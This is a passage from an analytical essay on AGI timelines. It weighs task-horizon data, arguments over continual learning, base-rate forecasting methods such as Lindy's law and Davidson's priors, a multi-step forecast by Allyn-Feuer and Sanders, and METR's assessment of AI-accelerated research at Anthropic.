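In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates that AI completes tasks of about nine minutes 80% of the time inside Google, and tasks of 16 minutes at the same rate inside OpenAI, after allowing for impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on test scores were 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI. The estimate in the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, was more than 100 times too long.

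These large ratios would do little to weaken a near-term forecast if real tasks followed the same trend a little later, since, as Naam points out, a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings. Naam's more serious claim is that the lag is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

The best reply comes from OpenAI's own figures. METR's curve, fitted to the two task lengths in the table (taking the middle of each range as 2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives these horizons:

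| Success rate | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The length of real-work tasks that agents complete with 50% success is growing about as fast as it has on METR's tests since 2023. At 80% success it has barely grown, which is Naam's point. The agents became much better at long tasks but still fail at many short ones. The 80% figures are less certain because they extrapolate the curve far below two hours, the length of the shortest tasks in the data.

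Part of the remaining difference comes from units, because METR measures how long tasks take newcomers, and Naam accepts that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. The mix of tasks also changes from month to month. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over. But according to OpenAI's September report, researchers were delegating longer and higher-level work over time, which would hide some of the progress.

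Whether the 50% or the 80% line matters more for AGI depends on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose an agent completes a three-hour task 46% of the time. If a check catches every failure and a person redoes the failed tasks from scratch, using the agent saves time only when checking takes less than about 83 minutes (46% of three hours). A computer can check a formal proof in very little time, so an agent that usually fails is still valuable in mathematics. Checking a legal strategy may take as long as devising one, so a 50% horizon is a poor guide to how much of that work AI can take over.

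### Work that nobody can grade quickly

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accepted that capabilities will keep improving quickly, but described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Gary Marcus had made a related point earlier that year in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He argued that the methods behind Anthropic's Mythos model probably work best in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answer, and that the model's gains there were therefore no evidence of an important step towards broad superintelligence.

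Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to reach the level of Nobel Prize winners within a few years, but has a milder version of the same doubt. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he was about 90% confident that AI would reach that level within ten years. Apart from wars and other shocks, his one fundamental uncertainty was about tasks that nobody can verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He thought the risk was small because training on verifiable tasks was already improving AI's performance on other kinds of work. If he is wrong, he said, AI will do all verifiable tasks but only some of the others.

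OpenAI's newest model seems to illustrate the gap. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, and that most users' reactions were negative. Users of another model might judge it differently, so this is weak evidence about the field.

OpenAI's breakdown by type of task fits the pattern poorly. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A computer can test infrastructure code, but nobody can mechanically grade a progress report,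 so a simple version of the theory predicts the opposite order. But the tasks differ in difficulty, and the success rates in OpenAI's September report exclude every session whose outcome was unclear, a large share of which probably involved open-ended work.

### Learning on the job

The obstacle people name most often is continual learning, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most AI systems cannot do this. Developers train a model, fix its parameters and release it. From then on, it can use only what it learned in training and what is in its context window, the text it can consider at once. If a user corrects a mistake, the model will repeat it in later conversations unless someone has saved the correction in a file for it to read. Developers could keep adjusting the parameters after release,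 but simple ways of doing so often damage skills the model already has.

In June 2025, Patel argued that this is a bottleneck. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* recounts that he called it a "huge huge problem", and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed on Patel's podcast. Patel argued that employees are valuable mainly because they absorb context and learn from their failures over months. He compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone by letting each pupil play once, sending them away, and giving the next pupil written notes on the mistakes. He gave even odds that AI would learn a job as easily as a person by 2032.

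Amodei replied to this argument in the February interview. He said broad training gives a model more knowledge than any one person has, so it has less to learn when it starts a job. It can also learn from its context window, which at a million tokens can hold what a person would take days to learn. He thought the two together might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", a higher bar than AGI. He also saw a good chance that Anthropic or others would solve continual learning itself within a year or two.

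His evidence came from programming. Some of Anthropic's engineers no longer wrote code, and few people complained that Claude lacked a year's experience at the company. It read the codebase and then did the task. Patel answered that programming is unusual because a codebase is a written record of the job, while a video editor's knowledge of what one client likes is mostly unwritten. They disagree mainly about how much of the knowledge used in other jobs is, or could be, recorded.

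By a rough calculation, context windows would have to grow from a million tokens to 20 million to hold as much as a person could read in six months of full-time work. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which a person reads in some 50 hours, and six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours. Amodei regards longer contexts as an engineering problem, mainly one of storing the values that the model computes for everything it has read. Patel pointed out that context windows grew from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens between 2020 and 2023 and then grew little for about two years, and that users notice models getting worse as the text gets longer. Amodei attributed this decline to training on shorter texts than the model later has to handle.

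Byrnes thinks longer contexts cannot solve the problem. He argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that people learn by changing their brains, and that a model with fixed parameters cannot reproduce this by imitating what people write. He imagines training a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then putting several textbooks on the subject into its context window and asking questions that go beyond the books. He predicts that the model would fail, however long it was allowed to think.

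He reasons that, to produce each token, the network passes the text through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can build only on the layers below it. Concepts in linear algebra also build on each other, so eigenvectors make no sense to someone who does not understand matrices. The model would have to work through all of these concepts in a single pass, then start again on the next pass because its parameters have not changed. Its own notes would not help, since they would be more text that it does not understand. A student's brain, by contrast, changes over weeks of studying the same books.

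Another researcher replied that notes do carry understanding forward. A conclusion that the top layers reach in one pass becomes text that the bottom layers can use in the next, and reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to itself. Reasoning models already overcome the limit on depth this way. The researcher agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test, but doubted that automating AI research requires learning that deep, because the field's main concepts are already in the training data.

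Nobody had run the experiment when the two argued, and it would be hard to run well. A small model trained without linear algebra would probably fail, but small models are poor at linear algebra even when trained on it. A conclusive test would need a very large model, which would be expensive to train.

Byrnes also cited reports from mathematicians that language models, for all their achievements, had not produced useful new concepts. That evidence has weakened. Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have since proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #196*. Armstrong and Sotala had used that problem as their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict. The proof does not answer the linear algebra question, though, because Claude had already been trained on a century and a half of number theory.

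Even if Byrnes is right, his argument rules out only one route to AGI. A developer could build a system that keeps changing its parameters, which he says his argument doesn't cover. Sakana AI, a research company, published a possible method in February 2026. It trains a second network to read a document and immediately produce a small set of changes to a language model's parameters. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning, because he thinks learning a new field takes more than storing a document.

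Other researchers are divided as well. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans*, argue that models can learn continually within the context window. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, note that most of the field treats continual learning as a problem of managing context, and examine when a model has to learn in a fuller sense. Better tests may help resolve the disagreement. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, introduces a test that goes beyond memory to check whether a system revises outdated beliefs, combines new facts with old ones and knows what it does not know.

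### Who says that breakthroughs are missing

LeCun said repeatedly in 2025 that larger language models would not reach human-level intelligence. At the end of that year he left Meta to found a company that builds world models, systems that learn to predict what happens in their surroundings. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that the field was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research, because models generalise far worse than people. He expected that a system that learns as well as a person would arrive in 5 to 20 years. Both men run companies betting on a new method, just as Amodei runs one betting on the present approach.

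Like the critics, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks AGI might need more breakthroughs. At Davos in January 2026 he put the number at one or two, and mentioned continual learning, learning from a few examples, better long-term memory and better planning. He still gave AGI about a 50% chance by the end of the decade, even though he defines it more strictly than this report does, as a system with all the cognitive abilities of a person. He evidently expects breakthroughs of this size to arrive every few years.

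The widest sample comes from a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025. In it, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The question gave no deadline, so someone who expected a new method and AGI by 2030 could have given the same answer as someone who expected no new method and no AGI this century. It is also unclear whether "current approaches" included training models to reason, which had been in commercial use for only a few months. The survey is good evidence that most researchers accept the objection's first premise, that AGI needs something beyond present methods, but it doesn't show how long the missing pieces will take.

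### What became of earlier obstacles

Some obstacles that experts considered fundamental disappeared quickly. In January 2022 LeCun said a model could never learn from text alone that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By 2023 ordinary chatbots answered questions like this correctly because of larger models and more training.

Transformer reports an estimate that, when pretraining stalled in late 2024, a run large enough to continue the earlier trend would have taken about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. The company needed those chips to serve users and run experiments. The recovery of pretraining in 2026 suggests that this shortage caused the stall, and that people who blamed a limit of the method were wrong.

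Slow learning has lasted much longer. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, a 2016 paper by Brenden Lake and colleagues, compared people with a leading game-playing program. The program practised each video game for 924 hours and the people for two, yet the people were far better at *Frostbite*. Specialised programs have since learned many of the same games in two hours of play. But in November 2026 Patel said that people still master an unfamiliar game much faster than general AI models do. Ten years of work has produced remedies that succeed in one setting but have not carried over to the general models that matter most.

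Computer use is somewhere in between. Amodei recalled that scores on OSWorld, a test of using ordinary software, rose from roughly 15% to 65–70% in fifteen months. He guessed that AI would match a video editor with six months' experience in one to three years. Nine months later, Patel still could not hand over his video editing to AI.

These cases are too few to give a rate, and each side tends to cite the ones that suit it. A fair count would start from a list written in advance, and Hassabis's four items from January 2026 would be a reasonable choice.

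### What a named obstacle adds

A named obstacle lets people argue about two probabilities that the lack of a named breakthrough leaves blank. One is the chance *q* that AGI really needs the obstacle removed. The other is the chance *s* that somebody removes it in time. If *r* is the chance that everything else is ready within five years, and the three are independent, the chance of AGI in that time is

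*r* × (1 − *q* × (1 − *s*)).

Someone close to Patel's 2025 position might think that AGI almost certainly needs continual learning (*q* = 90%) and that continual learning has an even chance of arriving in five years (*s* = 50%). With *r* at 60%, the forecast is then 33%. Someone close to Amodei might choose *q* = 30% and *s* = 80%, which gives 56%. Patel's *q* with Amodei's *s* gives 49%, and Amodei's *q* with Patel's *s* gives 51%. A critic of the 56% forecast therefore has to be right about both *q* and *s* to bring it down to 33%, since being right about only one lowers it by 5 to 7 points.

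Evidence can bear on each part separately. If companies replace whole teams with models whose parameters never change, *q* should fall. If researchers find only remedies that work in narrow settings over the next ten years, *s* should fall for the five years after that.

Forecasters can also set a deadline for solving a named obstacle. Amodei saw a good chance of solving continual learning by February 2028. If that means 70% and a sceptic says 20%, then a problem still open on that date would favour the sceptic by 80 to 30, or about 2.7 to 1. A solution by then would favour Amodei by 3.5 to 1. Forecasters can't test predictions of an undescribed breakthrough this way, because nobody could tell whether it had arrived until AGI did.

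## Dating a breakthrough that nobody can describe

Even if the critics are right that AGI needs a new paradigm, it is still unclear when that paradigm will come. In *A Bear Case*, a sceptic predicts that none of the known ways of improving AI will be enough for AGI, but admits to not knowing the timings. Some forecasters try to estimate the timing from how often comparable discoveries have happened. Others list everything that has to happen and multiply the probabilities.

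### The age of the last breakthrough

Lindy's law is the rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will on average last about as long again as it already has. In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used it to forecast how long AI's progress will continue and when a new paradigm will arrive. In his example, a visitor who knows only that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago should not expect an eruption in the next hour, but if it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is likely.

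The rule follows from the assumption that the visitor arrives at a random moment between two eruptions. Let *a* be the time since the last one and *T* the whole interval. The fraction *a*/*T* is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The next eruption comes within a further time *t* only if *T* is less than *a* + *t*, which means that *a*/*T* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *t*). The chance of that is

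1 − *a*/(*a* + *t*) = *t*/(*a* + *t*).

Ten minutes after an eruption, the chance of another within the next hour is 60/70, or 86%. The chance is 50% over a period as long as the time since the last eruption, so the median remaining wait equals the wait so far.

Alexander dates the present trend in AI from 2019, so it is seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. The same formula can estimate when the next paradigm will arrive. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of an equally big advance within three years is 3/(9 + 3), or 25%. Modern deep learning was sixteen years old, so the chance of something on that scale reaches 25% after a little over five years. Alexander points out that people who expect language models alone to become AGI also expect to wait about three to five years.

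The answer depends heavily on how big an advance AGI needs.

| Latest advance of that size | Age in 2026 | Chance of another within 3 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks, 1950s | About 70 years | 4% | 7% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 16% | 24% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 25% | 36% |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 60% | 71% |

These figures are based on reading "on average" in Lindy's law as the median. Under that formula, very long waits are likely enough to make the mean wait infinite. If we instead require the mean to equal the time already passed, the simplest similar formula is 1 − (*a*/(*a* + *t*))², which raises the chance of another breakthrough like the transformer within three years from 25% to 44%. There is little reason to think either version is the correct one.

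### Where the rule fails

Lindy's law suits things whose typical lifespan nobody knows. It is wrong about people, since a ninety-year-old woman is unlikely to live to 180. It is also wrong about radioactive atoms, which decay at a constant rate, so an old atom will last no longer on average than a new one. Discoveries might resemble the atoms. If researchers found new paradigms at a constant and known rate, a forecaster could learn nothing about the next nine years from the nine since the transformer.

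The rule also gives strange results soon after an event. In 2018, a year after the transformer, it would have given an 83% chance of an equally big advance by 2023. Training on human feedback arrived in that period, but few people would rank it with the transformer.

The estimate of when the trend will end depends as much on the starting date as on the formula. Alexander concedes that starting in 2019 is somewhat arbitrary. Counting from 2010 lowers the chance that the trend ends within two years to 11%, and counting from 2024, when reasoning models arrived, raises it to 50%. Both dates are defensible because progress sped up at each.

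People also write about a trend when it is attracting attention, not at random moments. If the number of people asking how long AI's progress will last doubles every two years until progress stops, about half of them will ask in the last two years. For a typical one of them, the chance that progress stops within two years should then be 50%, not 22%. The same correction shortens the expected wait for the next paradigm, since more people also ask about that as it gets closer. It therefore weakens near-term forecasts that rely on the trend and strengthens those that expect a new paradigm.

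Known limits should override Lindy's law. The law gives a seven-year-old trend a 41% chance of lasting another ten years. But if the trend depends on training computation growing fourfold a year, a leading training run would by then cost about a third of the world's annual output, so 41% is far too high. Alexander accepts this kind of correction and says the best forecast comes from understanding the process, as when epidemiologists predict an epidemic from how fast it spreads and how many people can still catch it. He recommends Lindy's law for people who distrust such models, and asks anyone who expects the trend to stop sooner to produce a model.

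Alexander's two forecasts also fit together awkwardly. If the end of the trend and the arrival of another transformer were independent, his starting dates would imply a 54% chance that the trend ends first. Alexander thinks they are linked, because he expects laboratories to ignore new paradigms while scaling works, then spend "a few months" in confusion while they test the proposals they already have. One reader on Astral Codex Ten singled out this point as persuasive. The switch to reasoning in 2024 supports it, but shows only that a remedy was ready that time. A sceptical reader wanted careful comparisons with the many failed forecasts of some technology by some year. Neither essay includes them.

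### Seventy years without AGI

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, worked out a more careful version of this approach and applied it to AGI. Davidson asks what someone should expect if they went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and have since heard only how much effort went into the field each year and that nobody had built AGI.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple answer. After *n* failures in a row, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success. By 2020, 64 years of attempts had failed, so the rule gave AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in the next year and a 20% chance by the end of 2036. Lindy's law also gives 20%, or 16/(64 + 16).

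Davidson rejected this answer because the same rule would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and 91% in their first ten. People knew even then that ambitious research projects rarely succeed at once. Davidson's remedy was to start from a much lower chance for the first year, 1/*N*. After *n* failed years, the chance for the next year is

1/(*N* + *n*/*v*),

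where *v* controls how quickly failure lowers the estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) illustrates the effect. Someone who starts at 1/100 and sees a hundred failed years should move to 1/200 if *v* is 1, but only to 1/110 if *v* is 10.

Davidson mostly set *v* to 1. The formula then works almost exactly like Lindy's law with *N* years added to the time already elapsed. With *N* at 300, Davidson's central choice, the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is about 16/(300 + 64 + 16), or 4%. Davidson chose *N* by comparing AGI with other difficult goals, including 11 ambitious aims in science and technology that took a median of 75 years to achieve. Davidson considered each of these comparisons weak.

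Counting growth in researchers or computing power instead of calendar years raised the estimated probability. Davidson combined the three methods and estimated about an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human for no more money, a stricter definition than the one at the start.

The calculation weakens the common argument against AGI that people have been trying and failing for seventy years. With *N* at 300, the 64 failed years lower the chance for the next year only from 1/300 to 1/364. According to Davidson, a forecast below about 5% for 2036 has to come mainly from a belief that AGI was likely from the start to take hundreds or thousands of years. The starting date also matters. Under Laplace's rule, counting from 1800, with the industrial revolution, gives a 7% chance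 of AGI by 2036, while counting from 2000, when by one estimate computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable, gives 43%.

Davidson deliberately left out any evidence about how close AI has come to AGI. In 2021, Davidson thought this probably made the near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. AI has come much closer in the five years since, so the omission probably now makes them too low. The 8% is a starting point for someone who has not yet looked at what AI can do.

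### Breakthroughs as random arrivals

A forecaster can also estimate a rate from several past breakthroughs instead of the age of one. The usual model treats them as random arrivals, like calls to a switchboard. If they come at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of exactly *k* in *t* years is

e^(−*rt*) × (*rt*)^*k* / *k*!.

Alexander's list has three landmarks in the 14 years after 2010: the transformer, training on human feedback, and chains of reasoning. At that rate, a forecaster should expect 3/14 × 5, or 1.07, in the next five years. The chance of none is e^(−1.07), or 34%, so the chance of at least one is 66%. The chance of at least two is 29%, and the chance of at least three is 9%.

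Lindy's law is the same model for a forecaster who has seen only one arrival and knows nothing else about the rate. Three arrivals give a better estimate of the rate, but still a rough one. Allowing for that uncertainty changes the three figures to 60%, 28% and 12%.

These figures depend on how many breakthroughs AGI needs, not on whether anyone can describe the next one. Needing three instead of one cuts the chance sevenfold, from 66% to 9%, while the most pessimistic interpretation of nobody being able to name the breakthrough, discussed earlier, cut a forecast by a little over half. Someone who thinks one, two and three are equally likely gets 35%. Hassabis said AGI might need one or two, and his 50% chance by the end of the decade falls between the 66% for one and the 29% for two, although he did not say he reasoned this way.

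Critics can fairly reply that it is impossible to count breakthroughs that nobody can describe. Named obstacles give a rough count, but one idea may remove several obstacles, and one obstacle may require several ideas. Forecasters who expect AGI soon but grant that it needs a breakthrough usually assume that a few will be enough. They need to justify that assumption, as do critics who assume that many are needed.

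*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from around the start of 2025, identifies only one major breakthrough, the training behind reasoning models, in the roughly two years between GPT-4 and OpenAI's o3. It defines AGI as AI that can replace people cost-effectively in more than 95% of economic activity. Its author thought AGI would take several more breakthroughs, at least one of them probably involving learning on the job. The author could hardly imagine AGI arriving before the end of 2028, and expected that reaching it within three or four years would take at least one breakthrough a year, each as important as reasoning models.

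The table shows what different counts imply for the next five years.

| How the forecaster counts | At least one | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's landmarks, 2010 to 2024 | 66% | 29% | 9% |
| The same three, 2010 to 2026 | 61% | 24% | 7% |
| Alexander's whole list, 1956 to 2026 | 30% | 5% | 0.6% |
| One every two years | 92% | 71% | 46% |

Even at one breakthrough every two years, the most generous count, the chance of at least three in three years is 19%. A forecaster who thinks AGI needs three more should therefore not expect it by the end of 2029.

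### Which landmarks to count

The rows of the table differ mainly because people choose the landmarks in hindsight. The modern period in Alexander's list starts at one landmark and ends at another, which makes the rate look higher. Including the two years since 2024, which have no entry, lowers the chance of at least one breakthrough from 66% to 61%.

The list also includes only what led to language models. It leaves out the system that mastered Go in 2016, the methods behind image generators, and backpropagation, the method for working out how to adjust each parameter, which made networks of many layers practical to train in the 1980s. A list of the decade's great advances written in 2016 would probably have featured game-playing systems most prominently. These omissions make the rate too low if AGI could have used any of the missing advances.

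Counting recent advances as separate breakthroughs can overstate the rate. Training on human feedback and chains of reasoning seem like separate landmarks in 2026, but a historian in 2060 might treat both as refinements of the transformer. That would leave one breakthrough in 16 years and, at that rate, a 27% chance of another within five years.

A landmark also has to be relevant to AGI. Better image generators, for example, would not help a model learn a job from its colleagues. If only half of future landmarks remove an obstacle to AGI, the chance of at least one useful breakthrough within five years falls from 66% to 41%, and the chance of at least two falls from 29% to 10%.

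The rate of breakthroughs may itself change. The easiest ideas tend to come first, so later ones take more work. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The doublings continued because the industry kept hiring. Alexander argues that new researchers normally offset the growing difficulty, roughly, but that the AI field has added them at an unprecedented pace. He therefore thinks Lindy's law overestimates the wait, especially if AI systems join the search.

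That argument depends on the growth continuing. In Davidson's model based on researchers, every 1% increase in the total work ever done has the same chance of producing AGI. If the total grows by 20% a year, each year contains about 18 such increases, but only about five if it grows by 5%. If the number of researchers stopped growing, breakthroughs would come ever more slowly.

A breakthrough also takes time to become a finished product. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander answers that developers spent most of that time scaling up, and that a new paradigm could now use the computing power they have already built. If scaling up still took two years, the idea would have to arrive in the first three years of a five-year forecast, and the chance of that would fall from 66% to 47%. But some of the wait may already be over, because researchers have worked for years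 on many alternatives to language models. If one of them is the answer, the remaining step is to make it work at scale, as developers did with STaR's approach two years after its publication.

### Multiplying the required steps

The opposite approach looks forward and lists everything that has to go right. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) takes this approach, and was entered in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected great progress in AI, and Sanders worked at OpenAI. But their forecast was for a very demanding kind of AI, which does nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour, with robot bodies where necessary, and is already in use on a large scale.

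They listed ten steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. The table groups the last five, which require that regulation, caution by AI systems, war, pandemics and economic depression don't cause a decisive delay.

| Step | Chance given in 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms for AGI | 60% | Not yet, though AI has progressed a great deal |
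| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% | True for some tasks with checkable answers |
| It costs less than $25 an hour to run | 16% | Present AI is far cheaper to run than their estimate for AGI |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in quantity | 60% | Some are cheap, but none is capable enough |
| Industry builds enough chips and power plants | 46% | Chip sales have grown much faster than they projected |
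| None of five possible delays is decisive | 38% | None has been so far |

Multiplying all ten probabilities gives 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that multiplying so many is "almost fated to produce low odds", but they challenged readers to substitute their own numbers and predicted that few would get above 10%.

"Transformative AGI by 2043 Is <1% Likely" argues that something fundamental is missing from AI's algorithms, and that nobody can say precisely what it is or whether it is a single thing. The paper still gives a 60% chance that somebody will invent it in time, which at a constant rate is about 20% in any five years. The missing breakthrough has little effect on the final estimate, which would rise only from 0.4% to 0.7% if somebody had already invented the algorithms.

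Much of the rest comes from the definition. AGI as defined at the start covers only cognitive work and need not be cheap or widespread. Keeping the two software steps and the five possible delays, and dropping cost, robots and factories, gives a 9% chance of AGI by 2043.

### How the steps have fared

The forecast runs to 2043, so nobody can settle it yet, but several of its assumptions already look too pessimistic, especially the cost estimate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated that a machine doing as much computation as a human brain would cost roughly $1 million an hour to run on 2023 chips. They thought AGI might need anything from a ten-thousandth of that computation to ten thousand times as much. In early 2026 Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens written by Claude Opus 4.6, which could do many programming tasks that take a skilled person hours. Users also paid for what the model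 read, but the total was far below $1 million an hour.

If AGI needs at most a thousandth of their figure for the brain, their own table of costs implies about a 73% chance of meeting the $25 target, instead of 16%. Their final estimate then rises from 0.4% to 1.8%. That condition may not hold, because present models still cannot do most jobs and the abilities they lack might need much more computation.

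Their projection of chip production was also too low. They considered it aggressive to assume that Nvidia's data-centre revenue would grow 50% a year to 2042. At that rate, revenue would have risen from about $16 billion a year in early 2023 to $36 billion two years later. It actually reached $115 billion. Part of the difference came from higher prices, so the number of chips grew less than revenue did.

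Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also used self-driving cars as a warning, since companies had spent some $100 billion without affecting the jobs of taxi drivers. By 2025 Waymo was selling more than 250,000 driverless rides a week. They had said that commercial success this decade would not surprise them, so Waymo's growth weakens their example more than their forecast. Their other example, radiology, held up better. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists, yet hospitals were still short of them in 2025.

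Robot prices have fallen faster than robots have become useful. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought a robot body could cost up to about $200,000, and in 2025 the Chinese company Unitree announced a humanoid robot for about $5,900. It could run and turn cartwheels but could not do a cleaner's job.

If the danger of a decisive delay were spread evenly over the twenty years, getting through the first three and a half without one would raise the chance of avoiding it from 38% to 45%. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected war and regulation to become more likely as AGI approached, so most of the danger may still lie ahead.

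### Objections to the long list

Ten steps with an 80% chance each give a joint chance of 11%. At 90% each, the joint chance is 35%, and an even chance requires 93% each. Small errors in these estimates therefore matter a great deal. If a forecaster says 90% per step out of caution when the right figure is 98%, the joint estimate falls from 82% to 35%.

Multiplying the steps' probabilities is misleading when the steps depend on a common cause. Suppose there is a 69% chance that AGI is fairly easy, in which case each of the ten steps has a 98% chance of success, and a 31% chance that it is hard, in which case each has a 40% chance. Each step then has an 80% chance overall, and multiplying these gives an 11% chance that all ten succeed. In this example, the chance is actually 56%, because the steps usually succeed together.

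Multiplying the probabilities still works if the forecaster updates after each step. In this example the first step has an 80% chance, the second 89% once the first has succeeded, the third 94%, and the later ones nearly 98%. Few people would raise their estimates that fast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they conditioned each step on the others. They assumed, for instance, that a world close to AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster. Conditioning also lowered some of their estimates, because governments that see AGI coming have more reason to regulate it or go to war over it.

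A list can also miss alternative routes. If a step with a 50% chance turns out to have a second, independent way of succeeding, also at 50%, its chance is 75%. The chance of completing ten steps is about 0.1% if each has a 50% chance, and nearly 6% if each has a 75% chance. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compare developing technology to crossing a foggy forest in which boulders block many paths. One open path is enough, so a traveller who has found only blocked paths hasn't shown that there is no way through. For this reason, they tried to describe their steps broadly, and invited readers who think AGI doesn't need robots to set that step to 100%.

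Listing the ways to fail may make failure seem more likely than it is. In a 1994 study by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, people put the chance that a randomly chosen death came from natural causes at 58% on average. Others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73%. People judge an event to be more likely when its parts are listed. In the same way, regulation, war, pandemics and depression may sound more threatening one by one than as "some event that delays AGI". Listing the ways to succeed could produce the opposite bias.

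In 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him even odds at each, and put his overall chance at about 2%. Trump won. Events with a 2% chance do happen, so one surprise does not prove the method wrong, but Trump's success at the early hurdles was a good reason to raise the odds at the later ones.

### What a single number hides

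People who refuse to list the steps make mistakes as well. In a 1973 experiment, the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel let people choose between two bets. One paid out if they drew a red marble from a bag that was half red. The other paid out if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most preferred the second bet, although it had only a 48% chance of winning. They had started from the 90% and adjusted too little for the number of draws. A forecaster who thinks of AGI as a series of likely steps can overestimate the chance of completing them all in the same way.

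The history of self-driving cars shows how this can go wrong. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected 31 predictions, made between 1940 and 2023, of when the cars would arrive, and judged 27 of them too optimistic. Car companies and technology executives made many of the predictions, often for dates only a few years away, and some had working prototypes. A demonstration can show that a car drives well on most days, but the car must also handle rare situations, and a company has to prove it safe, persuade regulators and run it at a cost that passengers will pay. A forecaster who had listed those requirements in 2015 would have had reason to doubt a date of 2019, even without knowing how engineers would meet any of them.

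## AI that does AI research as a substitute for named breakthroughs

A forecaster who cannot list what AGI still requires can instead argue that AI systems might find it. By late 2026, many near-term forecasts relied on automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work that produces better AI systems. The argument has three premises.

1. AI already speeds up AI research.
2. The speed-up will grow as AI improves.
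3. A faster search will find whatever AGI still lacks.

Kokotajlo used this argument when he predicted that present limits would disappear once AI does the research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop that the Georgetown research centre hosted in July 2025, describes disagreement over whether AI's role in research even mattered much. Some observers saw it as a step towards full automation, while others saw "a mundane extension of existing software tools".

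Unlike a trend line, the argument identifies a cause of progress, the research that AI systems do. It also gives a condition for progress to continue: each improvement in AI must add enough research to produce the next one. But it explains only the pace. Faster research can still pursue the wrong ideas, so a near-term forecaster also has to show that the missing ideas are the kind that faster research would find.

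### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI speeds up AI research comes from one company, Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

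The published case relies mainly on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many test scores. METR estimated that since October 2025 the index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October, so the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 depends on very few models.

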